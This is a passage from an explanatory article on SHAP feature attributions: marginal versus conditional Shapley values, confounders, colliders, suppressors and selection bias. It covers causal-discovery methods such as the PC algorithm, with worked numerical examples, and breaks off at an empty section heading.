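Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, then approximated it with the marginal one by treating the features as independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued that this approximation can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model, and developed estimates that account for the dependence. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal value function was the right quantity to use and that these intended improvements made SHAP worse.

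Their main argument is that a model which outputs A does not depend on B, so giving B any credit misdescribes the model. Crediting B does not actually break the rule that a Shapley value gives nothing to a player who contributes nothing, because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, the rule applies to the value function, not to the model. Under the conditional value function, learning B raises the expected output from 0.50 to 0.90, so B counts as a contributor even though the model ignores it.

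They also compared the two versions on linear models, taking a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal values came closer to this product, both on simulated data and on smartphone sensor readings. This is weak evidence, because a linear model's marginal Shapley value equals that product by definition, so anyone who doubted the marginal version would also doubt this measure of the true contribution.

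Rozenfeld argues that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and should be avoided. With two features, A and B, the conditional values are the average of two causal explanations, one in which A influences B and one in which B influences A. This is a good reason not to read conditional values as effects, but it matters less to someone who only wants to measure information, because B is informative about A whichever way the causation runs. Conditional values are also highly sensitive to sparse data, according to *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). For example, only one row in a table may have a particular combination of age, income and postcode, and an average over one row is unreliable.

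The argument for the conditional version begins with the unrealistic rows that the marginal version creates. If a table contains age and possession of a driving licence, the marginal calculation will give licences to some children. The training data contained no such rows, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but it still affects the attribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested the consequences on simulated outliers with 20 features, the first five of which broke the usual pattern. The model detected every outlier, but the marginal values failed to rank those five features highest in about a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values made far fewer errors. This test also favours one side, here the conditional version, because the correct answer was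 based on how the researchers generated the data, not on how the model worked internally.

More troubling, the marginal version can explain two models differently even when they make the same predictions. If A and B always agreed, a model that outputs A and a model that outputs B would make the same prediction for every real row. The marginal version would give all the credit to A in the first model and all of it to B in the second, while the conditional version would explain both models identically. This matters when one of the columns is sensitive. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal value for sex dropped to zero in the second network, but the conditional value stayed about the same.

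An auditor with only the marginal values might conclude that the second network had stopped treating men and women differently, even though hardly any of its predictions had changed. Developers could exploit this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier work on models that decide real cases entirely by a sensitive feature such as race but behave differently on unrealistic rows, so race gets no credit in the marginal values. The auditor therefore has to say what "not using sex" means. Functional irrelevance does not guarantee demographic parity, which requires the predictions to be statistically independent of sex.

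Frye and colleagues also prove that the conditional version answers the question about information when the model's output equals the true probability of the outcome. In that case, v(S) becomes P(y | x_S), the probability of the outcome given only the known features. They checked this on survey data by predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 combinations of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. These gains agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten features.

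### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They illustrate the first with a rejected loan applicant. They trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking spread credit to features that had little influence on the output. The drop in predicted risk doesn't show that the applicant would be more likely to repay.

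For the second, they used gene activity in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. A researcher choosing genes to test in the laboratory would not want to miss one because the lasso had kept a correlated gene instead. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking. However, marginal values did about as well when the researchers switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

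Conditional values can be true to the data without identifying causes. They did identify causes in the gene example because the simulated drug response depended only on genes in the table and could not affect those genes in return. In the salary data, the penthouse is a result of the salary, yet conditional values would attribute the salary to the penthouse as readily as to the degree.

Not everyone agrees that each version is sound when used for a suitable purpose. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that dividing a payoff among players does not match what people want from an explanation, and advises against Shapley values except in narrow settings where their interpretation is clear. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, still describes the choice between the two versions as unsettled,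 but treats them as answers to different questions. Treating them this way seems the most defensible reading of the evidence.

Practice is inconsistent. Gnasso notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the SHAP variant for tree-based models, use the marginal version by default, whereas *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. A chart labelled only "SHAP values" could therefore show either. Sarpong and Commey recommend that authors report the assumptions behind their attributions along with the results.

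### What "interventional" means in SHAP

Many papers and software packages call the marginal version "interventional", which makes it sound like an answer to Tom's question. The name comes from an equation that Janzing and colleagues use to justify it:

E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] = E[ output | do(inputs in S = x_S) ]

The intervention is on the model's inputs, which normally come from a person's real attributes:

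real attributes → inputs → output

Setting an input by do() cuts the first arrow, like overwriting a cell after the data have been collected. The other cells keep their usual joint distribution. Changing Anna's penthouse entry to "no" lowers her predicted salary but doesn't change her actual pay. A real change, however, can also affect other features, which is why *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses a causal graph in the value function.

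Even specialists blur the two meanings. Raskutti and colleagues define causal irrelevance by interventions that could change the outcome. Later they explain an image classifier with SHAP, filling in hidden pixels from 100 background samples, and say the result is aimed at that causal notion. But the calculation changes pixels inside the program and records how the output responds, so it concerns the function f.

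Changing an input can sometimes reveal a cause in the world, and Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when. They switch a yes/no feature from 0 to 1 in every row, hold the other inputs constant, and average the change in the prediction. A nonzero average identifies a direct cause of the outcome under these conditions:

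- The model reproduces the true probabilities exactly.
- The table leaves out no relevant variables.
- None of the features is a consequence of the outcome.
- The independencies in the data match those implied by the causal graph.

A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales fails the second condition if the table omits the weather, and the penthouse example fails the third. The stairwell lamp example fails the fourth because each switch is a direct cause of the lamp's state but is statistically independent of it. The average for each switch is zero, since flipping it turns the lamp on in half of the cases and off in the other half. When all the conditions hold, a feature with an average of zero is not a direct cause, though it may still be an indirect cause whose mediators are in the table.

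The choice of explanation then follows from the user's question:

| What the user wants to know | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which inputs moved the model's output in this case? | Marginal Shapley values |
| Which change to the inputs would have produced a different output? | A counterfactual explanation |
| Which features carry information about the outcome? | Conditional Shapley values of an accurate model |
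| Would predictions get worse without this column? | Retraining without the column and comparing the errors |
| What would happen to the outcome if someone changed this feature? | An estimate of the causal effect, from an experiment or from data combined with causal assumptions |

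## How a column comes to predict an outcome it does not cause

Cheryl's banana eating predicts her migraines because a potassium deficiency leads to both. Living in a penthouse predicts Tom's salary because his salary pays the rent. A SHAP chart could look much the same in both cases, but an analyst would need different checks to find out what was wrong.

A *pseudo-correlation* is an association between two variables in which neither causes the other. Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda (2025), in *A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, give the example of two effects of one cause. They warn that false causal beliefs may accumulate in companies and among the public if explanations keep including such columns. The link between the penthouse and the salary is not a pseudo-correlation, because the salary causes the penthouse, but moving into a penthouse would not bring a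 raise.

### Common causes

Let Z be the toss of a fair coin. A and Y each copy Z with probability 0.8 and take the opposite value otherwise:

A ← Z → Y

Of 1,000 rows, 500 have Z = 1. Of those, 400 have A = 1, as do 100 of the other 500. Among the 500 rows with A = 1, the 400 with Z = 1 have an 80% chance of Y = 1 and the other 100 have a 20% chance, which gives 340 rows, or 68%. The same calculation for A = 0 gives 160 rows, or 32%. A model that has only A should use it, since it moves the prediction by 36 percentage points. But setting A from outside does not change Z, so half the rows would still have Y = 1.

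Plecko and Bareinboim, in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, measure the non-causal part of such an association as

P(y | x) − P(y | do(x))

For A = 1 this is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, and for A = 0 it is 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18. They prove that the observed gap between two groups equals the causal effect plus the difference between these two terms. Here the causal effect is 0 and the difference is 0.18 − (−0.18) = 0.36, so the whole gap is spurious. An analyst with an ordinary table doesn't know P(y | do(x)), so this definition can't be used as a test.

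The analyst can compare rows that have the same value of Z. Among the 500 rows with Z = 1, Y = 1 in 80% of cases whether A is 0 or 1. Among the other rows, Y = 1 in 20% of cases, again regardless of A. An association that vanishes within groups like these is typical of a common cause. The check only works if someone has thought of the *confounder*, here Z, and recorded it accurately. If the table instead contains a version of Z that is wrong in 10% of rows, then among rows where this column is 1, Y = 1 in 78% of cases with A = 1 and in 62% of cases with A = 0. A careless analyst would mistake this gap of about 16 points for an effect of A.

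Flaxman and colleagues produced the same problem with columns from a real study and simulated outcomes. They added a noisy copy of a confounder that was missing from the table. The copy's true effect was zero, but a regression that held the other columns constant gave it an average effect of 0.06 to 0.37 standard deviations of the outcome, depending on how they had simulated the outcome.

Another warning sign is that a model gets worse in a new setting. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained models to tell cats from dogs after adding a watermark to 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. On new pictures with the same pattern, the models had an AUROC of 0.92, which is the chance of ranking a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The score fell to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on dogs and cats. Models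 trained with the watermark equally common on dogs and cats scored 0.89 on both test sets.

Clark and colleagues call their watermark a confounder, but they added it depending on which animal the image showed, so strictly it is an effect of the outcome. They used images, but one can run the same check on a table by testing the model on data from another hospital or year. A drop in accuracy means that some association has changed, but doesn't show which one. Steady accuracy proves little, because some common causes work the same way everywhere, just as Cheryl's bananas would still predict her migraines if she moved house.

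### Reverse causation

When the outcome causes the feature, the graph has a single arrow:

outcome → feature

A table exported after the outcome has happened often includes columns that the outcome affected. A hospital's records may show that patients on antibiotics often have infections, because doctors prescribe antibiotics for infections. Comparing similar patients removes an association that comes from a common cause, but it does not remove this one, because there is no third variable to hold constant.

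In the same simulations, Flaxman and colleagues added two more kinds of misleading column, one correlated with a real cause of the outcome and the other computed from the outcome itself. Once the regression included the real cause, it estimated an effect of less than 0.02 standard deviations for the first kind. For the second kind, it estimated an effect of 1.0 to 1.9 standard deviations.

Practitioners call a column of the second kind a *leak*. Flaxman and colleagues also planted one in data from a real marketing experiment, in which a retailer randomly chose who would receive an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. The column was the outcome plus random noise. With it, the model reached an AUROC of 0.998, and SHAP ranked the leak first. More worryingly, FADO, the neural network they had trained to estimate causal effects from a table, also estimated a large effect for the leak,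 as did an established method for estimating effects.

Nearly perfect accuracy on a hard problem is therefore a reason to look for a leak. Milder reverse causation doesn't produce such high accuracy, so the analyst has to check when each value was set. A value set after the outcome cannot have caused it. The date in the database may mislead, though, because a clerk can enter an old fact late or overwrite an early value with a newer one. Even the correct order of events can mislead, because people act on what they expect. Tom might rent the penthouse a month before a promised raise, which would make it look as if the penthouse led to the raise.

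### Colliders and suppressors

A *collider* is a variable with two causes in the graph, and it can make two unrelated things look related. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a patient who is supposed to fast before a blood test for diabetes but eats breakfast anyway. Both breakfast and diabetes raise blood glucose:

breakfast → glucose ← diabetes

In their simulation, glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

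where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, however much they ate. Breakfast alone is useless for predicting it.

It becomes very useful once the model also has the glucose reading. Write r = G − 85 − 0.4C for the glucose that the baseline and the breakfast leave unexplained. Without diabetes, r is only noise and lies around 0. With diabetes, it lies around 40. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of diabetes before the test, 0.15/0.85, by how much more probable this r is with diabetes than without. For normally distributed noise, the logarithm of the resulting odds is

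log(0.15/0.85) + [r² − (r − 40)²] / 200 = 0.4r − 9.73

Three patients with the same reading of 130 then have very different chances of diabetes:

| Carbohydrate eaten | Unexplained glucose r | Log odds | Chance of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 37 | 5.07 | 0.99 |
| 60 g | 21 | −1.33 | 0.21 |
| 110 g | 1 | −9.33 | under 0.001 |

A reading of 130 is normal for a healthy person who has eaten 110 g of carbohydrate, so diabetes isn't needed to explain it. After only 20 g, almost nothing except diabetes could explain the same reading. The predictions are correct, but someone who looks only at how they vary with breakfast will conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

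The Shapley value quantifies this. Given only a glucose reading of 130, the predicted chance of diabetes is 18%. For the patient who ate 110 g, revealing breakfast first leaves the prediction at 15%, while revealing it after glucose lowers the prediction from 18% to nearly zero. Breakfast's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, a reduction of about 9 percentage points. A Shapley value corrected with the causal graph would be zero for breakfast.

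Breakfast is a *suppressor*, a feature that improves prediction only by making another feature more informative. Deleting it would make prediction worse, because the variation in glucose unrelated to diabetes would have a standard deviation of about 14 instead of 10, and the test would separate healthy from diabetic patients less well. Clark and colleagues point out that suppressors differ from confounders in an important way. A model that relies on an unstable confounder may fail elsewhere, whereas a suppressor often improves the model.

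Knowing the common cause Z removes the association between A and Y, but knowing a collider such as glucose creates an association between its causes, breakfast and diabetes. Knowing a consequence of the collider, such as a doctor's note that the reading was high, can also create one. Adding columns to a model to "control for everything" can therefore introduce a misleading association as well as remove one.

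Comparing what a feature contributes alone with what it contributes alongside the others can reveal suppressors. Alone, breakfast has no association with diabetes, but it has a strong negative one once glucose is in the model. Martin and Haufe found a more dangerous case in a second simulation, where a high body mass index (BMI) raised the risk of diabetes. BMI and diabetes both affected two blood measurements that the model also used. Alone, a high BMI correctly predicted more diabetes. But with three features, BMI's contribution alone gets only a third of the weight in its Shapley value, and the rest goes to its contributions when one or both blood measurements are already known. Overall, the Shapley values made a high BMI look protective.

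A similar change appeared in real data on proteins in cells. On its own, a high level of one protein, PKC, predicted a slightly higher level of another, PKA, but PKC's Shapley values were mixed or even negative. The published causal graph connects the two through several colliders, which makes collider bias a plausible explanation.

A feature that is useless alone but predictive together with another may still be a cause of the outcome, so it is worth checking the causal graph before dismissing it. For example, when two switches control a stairwell lamp, neither switch's position alone predicts whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it, and flipping either switch changes the light.

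### Selection of rows

A collider can do its work before the analysis begins, by deciding which cases get into the table. Suppose 100 people apply to a firm. Half have a referral from an employee, and half have the skills for the job, independently of each other, so there are 25 people of each combination. The firm hires everyone who has a referral or the skills. Skilled people perform well, unskilled people do not, and the referral makes no difference:

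referral → hired ← skill → performance

Among the applicants, 25 of the 50 with a referral would perform well, and so would 25 of the 50 without one. The firm hired everyone with a referral but only the 25 others who had the skills, and its table contains only these 75 people. In the table, 25 of the 50 people with a referral perform well, compared with all 25 of those without. A model trained on this table will predict worse performance for people with a referral. That is correct for the current staff, but if the firm uses the model to screen applicants, it will give referred people lower scores even though they are just as likely to perform well.

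The check for suppressors does not detect this, because the referral predicts poor performance on its own in the staff table. The collider, hiring, is also missing from the columns because everyone in the table was hired. Isozaki and colleagues note that an association that remains after every adjustment for the other columns may still come from a hidden variable or from selection rather than a direct cause.

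The evidence is in the cases missing from the table. Two-thirds of the staff have a referral, but only half of the applicants do, which shows that hiring depends on referrals. To find out whether hiring also depends on something connected with performance, the analyst has to ask the people who do the hiring. The same question arises when a bank knows the repayment history only of customers it lent to, or when only satisfied customers answered a survey.

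Patients with more body fat are more likely to survive intensive care, which doctors call the obesity paradox. Plecko and Bareinboim cite evidence that the relationship is not causal but describe the full explanation as unclear. Selection could contribute, because the data include only people ill enough to be admitted, and thin patients may have needed a more serious illness to reach that point. But selection is only a guess here, and confounding could produce the same pattern.

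### Redundancy and regularisation

A model may prefer a non-cause even when all the real causes are in the table. Imagine a delivery company whose delivery times depend on distance and traffic. The dispatcher looks at both to set the driver's allowance, which does not affect the time:

distance → allowance ← traffic

distance → time ← traffic

Distance and traffic affect both the allowance and the time, so comparing trips with the same distance and traffic would show that the allowance doesn't affect the time. But a model doesn't need this comparison if the allowance alone predicts the time well enough.

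Regularisation can make a model use a correlate instead of the causes. The lasso minimises the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Suppose that, on a standard scale, time is distance plus traffic, and the allowance is the same sum plus rounding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Let λ be 0.1. The true formula has no error and two coefficients of 1, so its total is 0.20. A formula that uses only the allowance has one coefficient of 1, for a penalty of 0.1, and an average squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, so its total is 0.14. The lasso will therefore keep the allowance and drop both causes.

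When two columns predict an outcome about equally well, chance may decide which one ranks as more important. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model with two closely correlated features, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. Across 20 training runs on the same data, with only the random seed changed, SHAP can rank income first in about half of the runs and the debt ratio first in the others. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and think the true share is probably higher.

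Some types of model divide the credit more unequally than others. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. If the first tree happens to use income, it captures most of the information that the two columns share, so the debt ratio adds little to later trees. In an idealised case, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the favoured column gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between the columns, or about five times at ρ = 0.9. In a random forest, which trains its trees independently and averages them, the shares become more equal as the number of trees grows.

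Like Wang and colleagues, they recommend comparing several models, here at least five trained with different seeds. They advise reporting a tie if the average difference in importance between two features is less than 1.96 times its standard error. This identifies rankings that could be due to chance. It would not flag the driver's allowance, which ranks above distance and traffic in every run because it summarises both.

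For that case, Dillon and colleagues use a chart that groups columns by how much their information about the outcome overlaps. The allowance would appear next to distance and traffic, and the analyst could ask which of them influences the others. The chart does not show this, because overlap has no direction.

### Indirect causes

An indirect cause does influence the outcome, so naming it in an explanation is not the same mistake as naming the penthouse. But it duplicates its mediator, as a degree duplicates job grade if the degree raises pay only by raising the grade.

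How the duplicate shows up depends on the method. Conditional Shapley values can credit both columns, so the reader sees one reason listed as two. Isozaki and colleagues object that several similar explanations are redundant and hard to understand, and they would show only direct causes. Other methods give the mediator nearly all the credit. The table below comes from simulations in which Flaxman and colleagues knew each feature's role. They averaged the results over 50 datasets for each role. The first three columns of numbers give the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, as the feature rises from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The SHAP values are on another scale and can be compared only with one another.

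| Role of the feature | True effect | Estimate from correlation | Estimate from regression | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.52 |
| Effect of the outcome | 0 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 0.52 |
| Collider, an effect of the outcome and another feature | 0 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 0.53 |
| Shares a cause with the outcome, and the cause is in the table | 0 | 1.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Indirect cause, and the mediator is in the table | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

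SHAP does not distinguish a direct cause from an effect of the outcome. It also gives almost the same low value to the indirect cause, which has a large effect, and to the confounded feature, which has none. Both predict the outcome well alone and lose their importance once the model has the variable in between. The graphs differ only in the direction of one arrow:

feature → mediator → outcome

feature ← common cause → outcome

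An analyst who sees a feature's importance vanish therefore has to know which of the two columns influences the other. This matters most to people who want to act on an explanation. An employee cannot simply change their job grade but may be able to get a degree, which an explanation restricted to direct causes would leave out.

### Bugs, discounts and advertising

Several of these problems occur together in Dillon and colleagues' simulation of subscription renewals. They generated 10,000 customers and trained a gradient-boosting model on eight columns. SHAP ranked the discount, advertising spending per customer and the number of reported bugs as the three most important. Two of these have no effect on renewal, and the third affects it in the opposite direction from what its SHAP values suggest.

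Because the data are simulated, one can look up the reason in the code. Each customer gets a score, and a higher score means a higher chance of renewal. Its main terms are

0.18 × need + 0.08 × usage + 0.1 × economy + 0.05 × discount − 0.0025 × bugs faced + 0 × ad spend

"Need" is how much the customer feels they need the product. Neither this nor the number of bugs they actually faced is in the table.

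**Reported bugs** look helpful because of the missing need:

reported bugs ← need → renewal

The bugs themselves do far too little harm for it to show. A one-unit increase in need, about one standard deviation, raises the score as much as 72 bugs lower it.

**Discounts** look harmful for a similar reason. The sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and those customers often leave anyway. Even the largest possible discount, 50%, adds only 0.025 to the score, too little to offset the 0.18 lost when need drops by one unit. Holding the other columns constant does not fix this, because none of them measures need directly.

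**Ad spend** looks effective although its coefficient is exactly zero. The company spends more on customers who use the product heavily and on those with a recent upgrade, and both groups tend to renew:

usage → ad spend ← recent upgrade

usage → renewal ← recent upgrade

Ad spend is another case like the driver's allowance. Usage and the time since the last upgrade are both in the table, but ad spend summarises them in one column, and Dillon and colleagues attribute the model's reliance on it to regularisation. Because these confounders are recorded, double machine learning can adjust for them, and it correctly finds no evidence that ad spend affects renewals. However, an analyst might never think to run it, because the claim that advertising increases renewals is less surprising than the claim that bugs do.

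In this example, a better regional economy makes renewal more likely, and the SHAP values closely follow that true effect. The simulation draws the economy column at random, so it shares no causes with renewal and overlaps with no other feature. The chart of overlapping columns shows it as separate from all the others. But the discount and reported bugs also look fairly independent there, because the chart can only compare columns in the data. Only someone who knows the business could say that customers' need for the product, which has no column, affects those two and not the economy.

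The number of sales calls is partly an indirect cause. Each extra call adds 0.005 to the score directly, 0.015 because it counts as an interaction with the customer, and 0.018 because it increases the customer's need for the product, apart from some smaller effects. SHAP gives most of the credit to the separate column for interactions, so it understates the effect of a call. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values came closer to the true effect. This worked because the simulation assigns calls at random. A real sales team chooses whom to call, and if it concentrated on customers who were about to leave, calls would look as harmful as discounts.

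## Second step, drawing the causal graph behind the table

An analyst can ask a sales team how it chooses whom to call. Answers to questions like this supply much of a causal graph. It is best to collect them before running any algorithm, because they can settle the direction of an arrow that the data leave ambiguous.

### What people already know

Time order is usually the easiest to establish. The analyst notes when each column's value became final and rules out all arrows from later columns to earlier ones, except where people may have acted on what they expected the later value to be. But time order doesn't show that an earlier column influences a later one.

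The people who run a process often know what sets a value. A dispatcher, for example, can confirm that distance and traffic determine a driver's allowance. If software computes a column from other columns, the arrows into it come from the columns in the formula. Past experiments also help. If a company once assigned discounts at random, nothing else in the table influenced the discount in those rows, so no arrows point into it. A difference in renewals between the discount groups then shows that the discount affects renewals, but not whether it does so directly.

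The analyst should also add to the graph any suspected causes that have no column in the table. One way to find them is to ask, for each pair of columns, what could influence both. In the simulated subscription business, asking this might have led the analyst to customers' need for the product, which affects both bug reports and renewals.

Experts will disagree about some arrows. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, describe a graph of Alzheimer's disease that other researchers built with five experts. The experts' own graphs differed substantially, and the final graph keeps every arrow that at least two of them supported, so three of the five may have left out an arrow that it shows as settled. A graph is more informative if each arrow is labelled with how many experts support it, why, and what evidence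 would change their minds. If a disputed arrow affects the explanation, the analyst can keep both versions of the graph and check whether they lead to the same conclusion. For a graph of bus delays in Sweden, experts instead listed some arrows that must exist and some that cannot, and left the rest open.

Experts who agree about the biology can still disagree about whether smoking directly causes respiratory disease, if only one of them treats lung damage as a separate variable. In *Causal Order*, Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend asking experts for a *causal order*, a ranking in which every cause comes before its effects. They prove that an expert who knows all the causal relationships, but is asked about only two variables at a time, can produce a wrong graph but always produces a correct order.

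They also tested 15 people with no training in causality. When these people judged each pair of variables separately, their answers sometimes formed loops, three on average for one medical graph. The loops disappeared when people judged three variables at a time and a majority vote settled each pair. The comparison is biased towards the second procedure because the researchers used the correct graph to break ties.

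### The PC algorithm

*Causal discovery* means inferring a causal graph, or part of one, from data. One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, named after the first initials of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who published it in 1991. Explanation methods such as CENNET and Causal SHAP use the PC algorithm to get the graph they need.

PC relies on tests of conditional independence. Two columns are conditionally independent given a third if, among rows with the same value of the third, knowing one column doesn't help to predict the other. The algorithm has four steps:

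1. **Full graph.** Draw a line without arrowheads between every pair of columns.
2. **Removal.** Delete the line between any two columns that are independent. Then test each remaining pair among rows that share the value of one neighbouring column, then of two neighbouring columns, and so on. Whenever a line goes, record the columns that made the pair independent.
3. **Colliders.** Find every trio X – M – Y with no line between X and Y. If M is not among the columns recorded for X and Y, draw X → M ← Y.
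4. **Propagation.** Wherever X → M – W and there is no line between X and W, draw M → W. The opposite arrow would make M a collider, and step 3 would already have found it. Similar rules prevent loops. Repeat until no rule applies.

In the earlier example, Z is the toss of a fair coin, and A and Y are noisy copies of it. PC starts with all three lines. No two columns are independent, so the first round of tests deletes nothing. In the second round, PC compares rows with the same Z and finds that A no longer helps predict Y, so it deletes the line between A and Y and records Z as the reason. The other two lines stay because Z predicts A even among rows with the same Y, and predicts Y even among rows with the same A.

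The result is A – Z – Y. Z is in the record for A and Y, so it is not a collider, and PC draws no arrowheads. Three graphs remain possible:

A ← Z → Y

A → Z → Y

A ← Z ← Y

All three imply that A and Y are independent given Z, and none implies any other independence. Such graphs are *Markov equivalent*, and independence tests cannot distinguish them, however many rows the table has. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) explains that this kind of search can at most find the whole class of equivalent graphs. But setting A to 1 instead of 0 raises the probability of Y = 1 by 36 percentage points in the second graph and has no effect on it in the other two. If the analyst knows that Z came before both A and Y, only the first graph is left.

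Colliders are easier. Suppose a table lists a patient's breakfast, diabetes status, blood glucose and a doctor's note about the glucose reading. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so PC deletes the line between them in the first round, without conditioning on glucose. Because glucose is not in the record for that deletion, step 3 draws breakfast → glucose ← diabetes. Breakfast and the note have no line between them because they are independent once glucose is known, so step 4 draws glucose → note, which completes the graph without any medical knowledge.

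If the table from the coin example had no column for Z, PC would keep the line between A and Y, because they are associated and there is no other column to hold fixed. A remaining line means only that no columns in the table can explain away the association. PC would not put an arrowhead on this line, but an analyst who knows that A came first would add one. The graph would then show A → Y, and A would look like a direct cause of Y even though setting A would not change Y.

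### What PC assumes

*Causal Discovery for Manufacturing Domains* (2016) states that, with perfect independence tests and three assumptions about the data, the PC algorithm is guaranteed to find every edge direction that the independencies determine.

The first assumption is the *Markov condition*, which says that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own direct and indirect effects. Without this, a line could survive between two columns that have no causal connection. Selecting rows can produce such a line. Given the staff table of the firm that hired everyone with a referral or the right skills, PC would draw a line between referrals and skills.

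*Faithfulness* is the reverse assumption, that columns are independent only where the graph implies it, and it justifies deleting lines. If the contraceptive pill's two opposite effects on thrombosis exactly cancelled out, pill and thrombosis would be independent, and PC would delete the line between them. PC does worse on the stairwell lamp with two switches. No two of the three columns are associated, so it deletes all three lines and returns an empty graph.

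The third assumption is that the table includes every common cause of its columns. Leaving out Z violates this assumption, and an inaccurate column can too. With the version of Z that is wrong in 10% of rows, a gap of about 16 percentage points remains between rows with different A, so a sufficiently powerful test will keep the line.

PC also needs enough data, because it deletes a line whenever a test fails to find an association. With 1,000 rows, a standard test would almost always detect that 16-point gap. With 100 rows, it would miss the gap more often than not, and PC would delete the line. PC would be just as likely to delete the line for a real effect of the same size.

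One wrong test can also affect other parts of the graph. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), such errors can create false colliders, and the propagation rules then spread the wrong directions. *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) adds that in finite samples the output may contain a loop, or a line with an arrowhead at both ends. Either is a sign that at least one test was wrong or an assumption failed, but the absence of both is not evidence that the tests were right and the assumptions held.

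### Methods with other assumptions

FCI (Fast Causal Inference) extends PC to tables with hidden common causes and selected rows. It puts a circle at the end of a line when the tests can't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there, and it draws a two-headed arrow between two columns that share a hidden cause. For the table with only A and Y, it correctly returns a line with a circle at each end, since A may cause Y, Y may cause A, or something else may cause both.

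LiNGAM can find causal directions that PC cannot determine. It assumes that every variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent, non-normal noise. The basic version also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Suppose X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X plus independent noise that is also −1 or 1 with equal probability. If we predict Y from X with a straight line, the error is the noise, which has the same spread whatever X is. If we predict X from Y, the best line is Y/2, and the error is zero when Y is −2 or 2, but −1 or 1 when Y is 0. Because this error depends on Y, Y cannot be the cause under LiNGAM's assumptions. If X and the noise were both normally distributed, the two directions would fit equally well.

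Invariant causal prediction needs data from several environments, such as cities, hospitals or years. It relies on the relation between an outcome and its direct causes staying the same when other parts of the system change. For example, two cities might have the same pay scales, but one has more graduates and cheaper penthouses. People with the same education would earn the same in both cities, but people who rent penthouses would earn less in the city where penthouses are cheaper.

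The method tests every set of features, including the empty set, to see whether the outcome's probabilities given those features are the same in every environment. It then reports the features that appear in every set that passes. Here only education on its own passes. Adding the penthouse makes the relation differ between cities, and the empty set fails because average pay differs. If both cities had the same share of graduates, the empty set would pass too, and the method would report no causes. If the pay scales differed, no set would pass. The method therefore needs environments that differ a lot, but not in what directly sets the outcome.

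### Direct causes and the Markov blanket

Feature-selection software often searches for the smallest set of columns that predicts the outcome as well as the whole table does. Ideally this is the outcome's *Markov blanket*, the smallest set that leaves every other column with nothing to add. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, it contains the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Consider this graph:

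body weight → diabetes → glucose ← breakfast

The Markov blanket of diabetes contains all three other columns, but only body weight is a cause. Glucose is an effect, and breakfast is a suppressor. An analyst who presents all the selected features as causes of diabetes would be wrong about glucose and breakfast.

PC separates them better. It draws no line between breakfast and diabetes, and it identifies glucose as an effect because glucose is a collider. It leaves the line between body weight and diabetes without an arrowhead, so the analyst still needs to know which came first.

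If all the features became final before the outcome, the table contains no effects of the outcome. The blanket then contains only the outcome's direct causes, provided there are no hidden common causes or selection. An analyst can therefore get closer to the direct causes by removing every column that came after the outcome, before selecting features or running PC.

### How well discovery works on real tables

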